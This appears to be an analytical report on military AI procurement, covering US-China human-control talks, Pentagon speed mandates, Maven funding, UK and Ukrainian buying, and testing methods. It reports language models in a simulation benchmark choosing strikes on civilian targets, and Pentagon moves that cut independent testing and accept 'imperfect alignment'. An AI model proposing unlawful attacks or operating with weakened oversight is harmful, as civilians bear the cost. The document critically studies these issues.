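If both governments would gain from a limit, they might try to agree on one. In its account of the September 2026 talks in Washington, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), China called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to prevent its misuse together. CBS News reported that the two governments had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Such a channel could help leaders stop a second exchange of fire, but a phone call takes too long to stop an exchange that lasts 20 seconds.

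The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi was speaking about AI in general. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the statement about military decisions in a television interview the next day.

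Bessent described the agreement in different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would arguably break a rule about "any" decision but not one about major operations. Under the later wording, an admiral could order a campaign and then let software choose every target.

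No written text settles which version the presidents accepted. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The two governments can put their agreements in writing when they choose to. After the September visit, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed numbered points on subjects including Iran's nuclear commitments and trade.

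*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. But without a definition of "involved", or a way to check the other side's settings, a defence ministry has little reason to think its rival less likely to go fast.

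## How speed and scale claims change what defence ministries buy

A ministry that expects its rivals to adopt AI fast has a reason to buy fast itself. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, set purchasing rules based on this reasoning in a Department of War memorandum he issued on 9 January 2026. The memorandum is officially a strategy, but much of it consists of orders on what officials should measure, which products they should prefer and which requirements they may set aside.

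### The rules of January 2026

Hegseth started seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to reach a first demonstration by its military users, and its leader must show progress every month to deputy secretary Steve Feinberg and technology chief Emil Michael.

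The monthly reports focus on "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics", which Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to devise. He defined neither term. Presumably, deployment velocity is how soon a tool reaches its users, and operational cycle time is how long they take to finish a task with it. A project could score well on deployment velocity by delivering a new tool every month, even if none of the tools saved its users time.

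Hegseth also wants the armed forces to be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for models. If a company releases a model on 1 March, it and the Pentagon have until the end of the month to install it on closed networks, get security approval and connect it to tools such as Maven. A supplier that needs 60 days starts at a disadvantage, even if its model gives better answers.

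The order requires a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so a commander could apparently keep an older model that works. But the pace would be hard on the people who have to check new models. If four suppliers each released a model every two months, a new one would arrive about every 15 days.

The Pentagon's experience shows how ambitious 30 days is. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, he gave them six months. Replacing a supplier takes more work than updating a model from the same one, but Michael said, in remarks quoted by CSIS, that he couldn't easily switch to other models because classified systems require so much integration work. He also promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. Avoiding that dependence is a good reason for a quick-replacement rule, but it is unrelated to the pace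 of combat.

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security approvals, contracting rules, test and evaluation, and limits on data sharing. Michael's office runs the board and receives the monthly speed reports, so it will learn when a requirement is delaying a project and can waive it. But Hegseth gave no office the job of reporting what went wrong after a waiver.

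The board cannot waive laws, so the Pentagon can say that the legal limits remain. But many of the Pentagon's safeguards are its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Hegseth did not say whether the board can waive that directive.

Future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Exercises that do not "meaningfully" include AI or autonomous systems face a budget review. Use is some evidence of quality when people are free to refuse a tool, as the special operators who disconnected Maven in Somalia were. But a unit that could lose money for leaving AI out of an exercise has a reason to keep using a bad tool, so the number of users is then weaker evidence that the tool works.

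Some of the other orders address the data-sharing problems for which there is better evidence. An office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers must also buy systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can add software without the main contractor's help. Both requirements would be sensible even if no opponent had AI.

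### Why fast combat does not require fast buying

A missile that arrives in 30 seconds limits how long a ship's crew can deliberate, but not how long the navy can spend choosing and testing the ship's defences. If anything, the less time a crew has to correct a mistake, the more work the buyer has to do beforehand. The programmers who gave Patriot its broad criteria for recognising missiles had far longer than the minute its crew had to judge the Tornado.

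Quick purchases make military sense only if the problem changes faster than the ministry can buy. Hegseth's memorandum contains this better argument in a phrase about pushing updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

The effect of a slow purchase depends on how soon the product becomes obsolete, and can be estimated without considering the speed of battle. Suppose an enemy changes the radios on its drones every six months, and a company designs a jammer on the day of a change. If the army takes one month to buy the jammer, it is useful for five months. If buying takes a year, the jammer is obsolete before it arrives. Software that counts airliners on a runway stays useful for longer, because airliners look much the same for decades. If the army takes a year to buy it instead of a month, the army loses 11 months of use, but the software still works when it arrives.

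### What "imperfect alignment" means

In his most criticised sentence, Hegseth says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what its developers or users intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, the Pentagon would accept software that sometimes pursues the wrong goal in order to have it sooner.

"Imperfect alignment" could also have a milder meaning, that some offices still object when a project goes ahead. The memorandum uses forms of the word "alignment" in two other places, both times to mean agreement between policies. This reading fits the nearby complaints about bureaucracy, but the sentence comes in a passage about AI as a race, and Hegseth did not explain it. An official who wants to skip a safety review could cite the sentence under either reading.

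In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung quote the sentence as evidence that the Pentagon now treats safeguards as liabilities. They argue that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance, and that the memorandum gives no detailed guidance on obeying the laws of war. They are mostly right about the measures. Hegseth did ask for a measure of "mission impact", which could include performance, but the memorandum's unclassified text does not require anyone to report how often a system is wrong.

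Hegseth defended the policy in a speech at SpaceX three days after signing the memorandum. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official news article by Lopez, reports him saying that the Pentagon would treat barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. His point about risk is fair, since soldiers can die because a useful tool has not yet been approved. But he put testing on the same list as paperwork, even though testing is also how a ministry finds out whether a tool is useful.

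Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the product, but Hegseth's sentence applies one ranking to every case. Suppose three months of testing would hold up a program that summarises maintenance records and saves 2,000 staff hours a month. The delay would lose 6,000 hours. If testing had a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would take 20,000 hours to repair, it would save only 2,000 hours on average, so the Pentagon should skip it. Now suppose the program ranks targets and the fault is that it lists occupied houses. Hardly anyone would accept a one in ten chance of that to save 6,000 hours of staff work. The answer could change again for an urgent missile-defence update, where people might die during the delay.

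### Following Maven's money

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million. It was an indefinite-quantity contract, which lets officials place orders as needed up to the maximum. A year later the Pentagon raised that ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion through May 2029. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that the increase was for more software licences, as was the first order under the original contract, for $153 million.

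The stated reason for the higher ceiling was demand. Palantir says Maven's user base doubled every six months for more than two years, which roughly fits the public user counts for May 2025 and January 2026. But demand for licences doesn't show how much faster or better the new users make decisions.

On 9 March 2026 Feinberg made Maven a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the defence budget. He justified this by Maven's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. He wrote that the Pentagon had to invest now to maintain its "data-driven decision advantage", which assumes it already has one.

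The link to CJADC2 makes sense, because Maven's clearest strength is joining up data. But CJADC2 is a poor standard for judging a purchase, because a programme can hardly fail against a goal that nobody measures. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work.

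The new status came with a much larger budget request. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) sets out the budget line called Mission Command Applications, which pays for Maven licences, engineering, cloud computing and other companies' applications:

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| 2025 | over $103 million | planned spending |
| 2026 | over $240 million | planned spending |
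| 2027 | over $2 billion | requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | over $1.9 billion a year | planned requests |

The 2027 request is about eight times the 2026 figure, and the five years from 2027 total more than $9.6 billion. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would extend access to Maven. The often-cited $2.3 billion comes from another part of the budget documents and covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a second battle-management platform.

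Even $1.5 billion in one year exceeds the ceiling of Palantir's whole five-year contract. If most of the money is for Palantir, the Pentagon will have to raise the ceiling again or sign a new contract. Divided among the 100,000 people who were using Maven by September, $1.5 billion is $15,000 each. That would fall to $3,000 if the money brought the total to half a million users, but officials have not published a target.

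In the budget documents, officials justify the spending by citing scale and decision advantage. They write that Maven combines "thousands of discrete data streams" and secures an advantage "across all domains". They also promise rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to give DefenseScoop more information about the initiative that accounts for most of the increase.

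Officials give different reasons for Palantir's other Pentagon work. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with the company into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to deliver software faster and avoid resellers' fees. In August 2026 Feinberg told officials to find up to $244 million for Palantir's services, according to a draft memo described in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026). The memo does not name the programmes, but Feinberg cited the company's work on finding delays in the production and maintenance of munitions. If the supply of missiles limited the pace of strikes on Iran, this work could speed up a campaign more than choosing targets faster would.

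### What Congress has approved

Congress had not approved the 2027 money for Maven by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version of the defence spending bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026), but a committee vote does not release money. The Senate version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft for the committee's own use on 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

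Congress also writes a separate defence authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends spending levels. Both armed services committees supported the total the president requested, about 28 per cent more than in 2026. But as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* explains, the act does not provide funding, so passing it would not pay for any Maven licences.

In August 2026, McDougal expected lawmakers to pass stopgap bills and put off full-year decisions until well into the fiscal year (*How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans*). A stopgap normally holds each programme near its previous funding level. For Mission Command Applications, that would be about $20 million a month instead of the $167 million the Pentagon wants. Maven would keep running, but the planned expansion would have to wait unless lawmakers made an exception.

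Lawmakers agree with Hegseth about part of the problem. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that operations in 2026 had exposed a "lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". It recommended almost $92 billion more than the Pentagon's discretionary request. The committee named munitions, drones, air defence and shipbuilding among its priorities for the extra money, but not command software.

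The same committee found that faster funding does not guarantee faster buying. Almost a year after Congress passed a large one-time package in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of the package's defence money, a slower rate than for ordinary annual funds. Hegseth's memorandum relies on that package to speed up AI adoption. Waiving a test would not help much if the delay comes from too few contracting staff or the lack of a settled plan.

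Some lawmakers also want more control over the quick buying routes. A section of the Senate's authorisation bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), would withhold certain funds until the Pentagon reports on its special pathway for buying software and revises its use of that pathway. The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central list of test sites, which could shorten the wait for a test without removing it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets much of both bills as an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

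### Britain's three-month lane

Britain's defence ministry is also trying to buy faster, though it is spending much less and is more concerned about depending on foreign suppliers. Since April 2026 it has put purchases of software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a fast-track process designed to take three months. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* compares this with an earlier average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million.

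The three-month and 6.5-year figures cover different kinds of purchases. The older 6.5-year average includes large contracts of every kind, presumably including those for ships and armoured vehicles, while the fast lane takes products that suppliers can often demonstrate on a laptop. A fair test would compare software purchases of similar size before and after April 2026.

The largest British purchase explicitly linked to decision-making is a £900 million framework called Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence. A framework sets terms with approved suppliers so that officials can buy faster, without running a full competition for each order. The ministry is not committed to spending the full amount. The 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British companies, are to provide AI decision support for ASGARD, a British Army programme that connects sensors, software and weapons. The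 army presents ASGARD as a way to find and strike targets faster and at longer range, so "Accelerators" in the framework's name is a claim about speed in battle.

On 2 December 2026 ministers announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme to buy research from British AI companies. The two are worth £5.1 million, under 3 per cent of the scheme's budget. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. This has the same purpose as the Pentagon's 30-day rule, but Britain is paying for the ability to change models instead of setting a deadline for doing so. The armed forces could also use it to go back to an older model when a new one turns out worse.

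The other company, Doubleword, will receive £2 million to run open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on British computers. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. That would help with scale, because the same budget would process twice as much text or video, but the government does not claim that it will speed up any military decision.

CSIS supports quicker purchasing but argues that Britain's reforms have not yet adapted to AI. Standard contract terms cover patents and technical documents, for instance, but not training data or model weights. A ministry could buy a system in three months and then find that it has no right to let another company retrain it. Under the £180 million scheme, companies keep the intellectual property they create. This helps start-ups raise money, but the ministry could become as dependent on a British company as it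 was on a foreign one unless the contract also gives it access to the data and models.

### Ukraine's market for soldiers

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting front-line units choose what to buy. In April 2023 its government set up Brave1, which connects developers of military technology with soldiers, test sites and grants. In 2025 Brave1 added an online market where drone units can order equipment with points they earn for strikes confirmed on video. Destroying a tank earned 40 points that year.

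When units order their own equipment, they can buy quickly and developers can learn quickly. A unit whose drones keep losing their signal can order a different model next time without persuading a central office to rewrite the requirement. The developer finds out within weeks because orders fall. Orders are also better evidence of what units value than a count of licences, because units have to give up something else to place them.

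This kind of market suits cheap products that units replace often. If a £500 drone fails, the unit loses £500 and perhaps the chance to hit a target. A targeting network that every brigade shares is harder to buy this way, since one unit cannot try a rival network by itself. Crews also earn points for strikes that a camera can confirm, which may lead them to prefer an easy target on open ground to a more important one under trees. Brave1 is good evidence for fast purchasing, but it offers little evidence about whether software should make decisions at machine speed, because most of its products are drones and electronic equipment that people operate.

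### How suppliers sell bandwidth

Suppliers usually describe data overload as a problem of limited human bandwidth, which makes a machine with more capacity the obvious remedy. A company cannot sell a licence for other remedies, such as collecting less data, sharing files between offices or dropping reports that nobody uses.

Salesforce, an American business-software company, won an Army contract worth $5.6 billion over ten years in early 2026. Abou-Elias and Hartung quote the company's promise to bring scattered data onto "one interoperable platform" so that soldiers can make "quicker, more effective decisions". An evaluator can check the data sharing by counting the sources, but would need a comparison with how soldiers decided before to check whether decisions became quicker and more effective. Advertisers also use the phrase "machine speed". In September 2026 Defense One linked to a sponsored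 article called "Cyber Defense at Machine Speed" on the same page as Croxton's news report about Maven.

| Purchase | Value | Stated benefit | Kind of claim |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Maven, 2025 increase | $795 million | licences to meet demand | more users |
| Maven, 2027 request | over $1.5 billion | many data streams, decision advantage | scale and battle speed |
| Army agreement with Palantir | up to $10 billion | faster delivery, lower fees | buying speed |
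| Salesforce | $5.6 billion | joined data, quicker decisions | scale and battle speed |
| UK decision framework | £900 million | decision support for ASGARD | battle speed |
| Arondite | £3.1 million | interchangeable AI models | buying speed |
| Doubleword | £2 million | half the cost of AI output | scale |
| Brave1 market | varies | equipment that units choose themselves | buying speed |

None of the public justifications for these purchases includes a figure for how much sooner a commander would decide, though the ministries may have such figures in classified files. The most precise public promise is Doubleword's 50 per cent, which concerns cost rather than decision speed.

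Suppliers sometimes help to design the purchasing system. In February 2026 Feinberg started Business Operators for National Defense, a programme to recruit about 250 industry executives to help modernise procurement. People who have sold software know where contracts get held up, and the Pentagon needs that knowledge. But they are more likely to notice the steps that delay a sale than those that protect the buyer.

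Abou-Elias and Hartung cite a precedent for caution about such promises. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that each target needed only one laser-guided bomb. Congress's auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. Guided weapons later improved a great deal, so the contractors were right about where the technology was heading, but they had overstated the performance of the weapons the Pentagon had already bought.

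The suppliers' best reply is that slow purchasing also does harm, and that nobody audits it. Drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched while the Pentagon was working out how to buy software that could scan it. Project Maven began in April 2017, got its production contract for the Maven Smart System seven years later, and took almost nine years to become a program of record. Soldiers used versions of the software for much of that time, but part of the delay had little to do with whether it worked. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that an official blamed Congress for holding up the project's move to new offices.

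Delay also reduces competition. If Arondite's 80 employees each cost £80,000 a year, its £3.1 million contract would cover about six months of wages. A company of that size could not wait 6.5 years for a decision, but a large contractor can because it has income from other contracts. Ten companies already receive 39 per cent of the British defence ministry's procurement budget, and a slow process helps them keep that share.

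These are strong reasons to shorten the process, but they don't show which steps to shorten. If an application waits in a queue for five months and is then tested for one, removing the queue would save five times as much time as removing the test. To remove the queue, the ministry needs buyers who understand the technology they are assessing, and Britain has only begun to train them. The first officials started a specialist course in buying experimental technology in March 2025, a year before the three-month lane opened.

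## Testing suppliers' claims before and after purchase

Even well-trained ministry buyers need tests that a bad product would fail. For hardware, they rely on acceptance tests, which check a product against its specification before delivery. If a bomb rack holds twice its rated weight in a test, other racks made to the same drawing should too, whatever country they are used in.

Test results for a learning system carry over less reliably to actual use, because its behaviour depends on the data developers trained it on and the data it meets in use. A detector can get worse without anyone changing the code, as Maven's did in the snow in Ukraine. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) therefore counts training data as part of the product. A ministry that gets the software without records of the training data, or without the right to reuse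 that data, may be unable to retrain the model.

Frequent updates also make test results go out of date. If a supplier retrains the detector to cope with snow, the new version may do worse in the desert. If new versions arrive every 30 days and a full test takes 60, soldiers will have stopped using each version by the time its test is finished. A reasonable compromise is to run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and repeat the full test after a major change, provided the contract defines what counts as major.

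Test conditions also differ from war. On a test range, the data feeds usually work and the supplier's engineers may be nearby. Goussac and Boulanin describe a dilemma for buyers, who must either wait for firm proof that a system is safe or find new standards of assurance. The wait could be very long, because formal methods for verifying reliability are hard to apply to machine learning.

### Turning "faster" and "at scale" into requirements

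A supplier can truthfully call its software fast if it produces an output quickly, so a buyer should measure the time to a valid decision. This runs from the arrival of the data until an authorised person accepts an option that would work. Suppose producing an option takes *g* seconds, checking it takes *c* seconds, and a share *v* of options are valid. If checkers reject every invalid option and the software then produces another, the average time to a valid decision is (*g* + *c*) / *v*.

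| Invented example | Time to produce an option | Time to check it | Share valid | Average time to a valid decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool A | 10 seconds | 110 seconds | 50% | 4 minutes |
| Tool B | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 90% | 2 minutes 13 seconds |

Tool A writes options six times as fast as Tool B but takes nearly twice as long to reach a valid decision. If the staff's existing method takes three minutes, buying Tool A would slow them down.

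For claims about scale, the contract should limit both misses and false alarms at the frequency of targets expected in use. Testing this directly takes a lot of work. If one image tile in 1,000 holds a target, testers need about 100,000 tiles to include 100 targets. They can reduce the work by measuring misses on a target-rich collection and false alarms on ordinary imagery, then calculating the share of flags that would be correct in the field. The target-rich collection has to include targets that are as well hidden as those in the field.

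Testing a detector on 100 targets gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If it finds 90 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent. Measuring rare errors takes many more trials. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

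The time people take to check the system's outputs needs its own test, with ordinary users late in a shift rather than the supplier's staff when they are fresh. Testers can plant errors among the outputs and count how many the users catch, since a short checking time could otherwise mean that users are approving everything.

A separate team should then try to deceive the system with decoys, cut off one data feed and delay another by an hour. The team will have to change its tricks between rounds, or the supplier will train the software on last year's decoys.

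The buyer should compare the product with the existing method, ideally with three groups: one using the old tools, one using joined-up data without AI, and one using the whole product. The second group matters because joining up data can save a lot of time by itself, as it probably did with Maven.

For software that finds rocket launchers and proposes ways to hit them, the contract might include terms like these, with invented figures:

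| Claim | Requirement that testers could check |
|---|---|
| Faster | Nine in ten valid decisions within five minutes of the data arriving |
| At scale | At least 90% of launchers found, with at most one false alarm per 100 square kilometres |
| Easy to check | Users catch 95% of planted errors at an average of 30 seconds per item |
| Works under attack | With decoys present and one feed lost, the share found falls by at most ten points, and users get a warning about the feed |
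| Better than the existing method | Crews do better than crews with the same data but no AI |

### What the US software pathway requires

The Pentagon tells programmes that consist mainly of software to use its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for delivering software in short, repeated cycles. To see whether the rules suit AI, Lugo and Davis took two invented programmes through the pathway's planning phase. The first combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The second calculates fuel-efficient flight routes and involves no machine learning. Comparing the two helps separate gaps in the rules that affect only AI from vagueness that affects all software.

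One analyst compared the Pentagon's rules and guidance, as they stood in November 2025, with five concerns. Coverage counted as explicit if the documents contained a direct instruction, such as a required item or a trigger for a decision. It counted as partial if the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was nothing useful. The targeting programme got one explicit rating and four partial ones:

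| Concern | Coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights | Partial | No minimum standards for the data's origin, labels and versions |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific guidance is outside the core rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model and fielded version |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or new approval |
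| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or decision gate |

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, whose users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures. An operator of the targeting system has to judge uncertain recommendations and notice when conditions have moved outside what the model can handle. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 responsible AI strategy call for accountability and human oversight, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan or require officials to verify, before development starts, that an operator will be able to override the system or switch it off.

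Government-wide guidance recommends that agencies keep control of their own test data and set standards that new versions must meet. But it does not specify how far performance may fall before someone has to act. Without that threshold for monitoring, a team may treat a retrained model as a routine software update, which could undo the benefit of a good earlier test.

The ratings are one person's judgements, and no second analyst checked them. A stricter analyst might have rated testing as partial too, since a programme office that overlooks the supplementary guidance could miss the AI-specific tests. The study also examined documents rather than real programmes. A careful office may do more than the rules require, and others may now do less because a board set up in January 2026, after the documents were written, can waive requirements not set by law.

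Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, with required content on data, retraining and oversight. An office could treat the oversight plan as paperwork, so the decision gate would matter more than the plan, especially if officials had to watch an operator stop the system before approving the next stage.

### The CJADC2 audit

In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that CJADC2 had no guiding framework or tracked goals. Auditors interviewed officials at all 11 US combatant commands, and several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort. The Pentagon had requested over $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025.

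The aim had kept changing. The Pentagon first promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO's auditors that this idea was now widely considered unrealistic. In October 2024 the Pentagon listed 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking targets and generating courses of action. GAO accepted that the list made the aim clearer, but the Pentagon still had no way to measure progress towards it.

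US Central Command told the auditors that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing and processing tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials told the auditors they believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. An NGA official also told Manson that the capacity with language models was 5,000. The corps's officials had presented that figure as a hope, so it may never have been measured. Neither the tenfold claim nor the 5,000 figure came with an error rate or a time per decision.

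One less dramatic result would be easier to test. An experiment linked logistics data to operational plans so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed course of action would run into supply problems. Previously, they gathered the information separately and combined it in documents and slides. An evaluator could time both methods on the same plan and count the shortages each missed.

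The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, which called for a framework. It replied that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would serve that purpose once it matured. GAO's online record of the audit lists all three as open. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort* (2025) covered only information sharing with partner countries, one of five parts of the CJADC2 plan.

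### Fewer independent testers

According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully reflect good practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. AI systems that learn need all of these. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

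The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reorganisation also eliminated a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. The number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

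The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. There were still about 3.8 programmes for each of the 45 posts, compared with 2.1 before the staff cuts. This is a rough comparison because not every employee oversees programmes, but it fits what the staff told GAO about their workload.

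In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, a fast track for prototyping and fielding. Staff warned that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. The middle tier is separate from the software pathway, so these numbers do not show how many AI tools have gone without independent testing.

Hegseth said he cut the Pentagon's testing office because it performed "redundant, non-essential" functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cut could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We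 mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Getting weapons sooner could justify accepting more faults if it protects more soldiers than the extra faults harm. But the Pentagon needs testers to find out how many faults there are. GAO found a greater risk of hidden shortcomings but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring when fewer people are looking for them. Congress had ordered the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 it had missed the deadline.

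### A benchmark for unlawful targeting

Speed and accuracy tests might not show whether a language model tends to propose unlawful attacks. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three general-purpose models for this tendency in 30 simulated air conflicts per model. In each conflict, six copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and strikes on 15 kinds of target. Five of the 15 were civilian: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

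| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Strikes on dual-use targets per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as power stations and railway stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, so attacking them may sometimes be lawful. Deliberately attacking a purely civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives.

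If its countries used all 252 actions allowed in each run, even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian strikes about 1.4 per cent of the time. The rates for whole runs are higher partly because each run gave the six countries many chances to break the rule. Picking at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run. The models clearly avoided these targets, but not reliably enough for anyone to trust their proposals without checking them.

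Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The benchmark had no human comparison, and no officer or lawyer reviewed the countries' choices before they took effect. It therefore measures what a model might propose, not how many unlawful attacks an armed force using the model would carry out.

The models became more willing to accept harm as the conflicts went on. Among strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, average expected civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these values on a few past attacks for each kind of target, so they are useful mainly for comparison. The increase is still a good reason to test models over a long scenario, because separate questions could miss it.

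GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini-2.5 from 2025, so the scores are poor evidence about the models that ministries are buying now. The method is more useful, since a ministry could repeat it whenever a supplier changes the model. Gemini-2.5 struck a civilian target in five of its 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 34 per cent. A ministry would therefore need many more runs, but thousands of simulated runs cost far less than firing thousands of missiles.

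### Responsible purchasing and the cost of delay

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can buy faster and still keep their commitments on responsible military AI. Their SIPRI report recommends that states:

1. build those commitments into their purchasing procedures, including requirements and contracts
2. publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods
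3. discuss responsible procurement in international talks on military AI

Late changes are expensive. If a ministry decides after delivery that operators must be able to see the evidence behind a recommendation, the supplier may have to rebuild the software. A supplier that knows about the requirement before bidding can design for it. Publishing exact pass marks might help an enemy work out how to fool the system, but a ministry could publish the test method and give the marks only to bidders.

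Goussac and Boulanin also insist that states need an independent way to check suppliers' claims, through their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A shared platform like this could save time because offices would not each have to invent their own tests.

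The opposing worry, that checks slow innovation, is strongest in wartime. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of defence AI, because it wants innovation to stay rapid. An army that is losing ground may sensibly use a drone that works 70 per cent of the time while engineers improve it. Yet Ukraine has not given up checks before purchase, since products funded or sold through Brave1 reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, though few details of it are public.

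SIPRI's case is plausible, but it rests on documents, interviews and a workshop, not on measurements showing that early requirements shortened a purchase. A 2026 GAO report offers some support. It found that nine middle-tier programmes that began with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them, which could delay delivery. These were weapons programmes, and software is easier to fix after release, but the findings suggest that starting before the technology is ready does not always save time.

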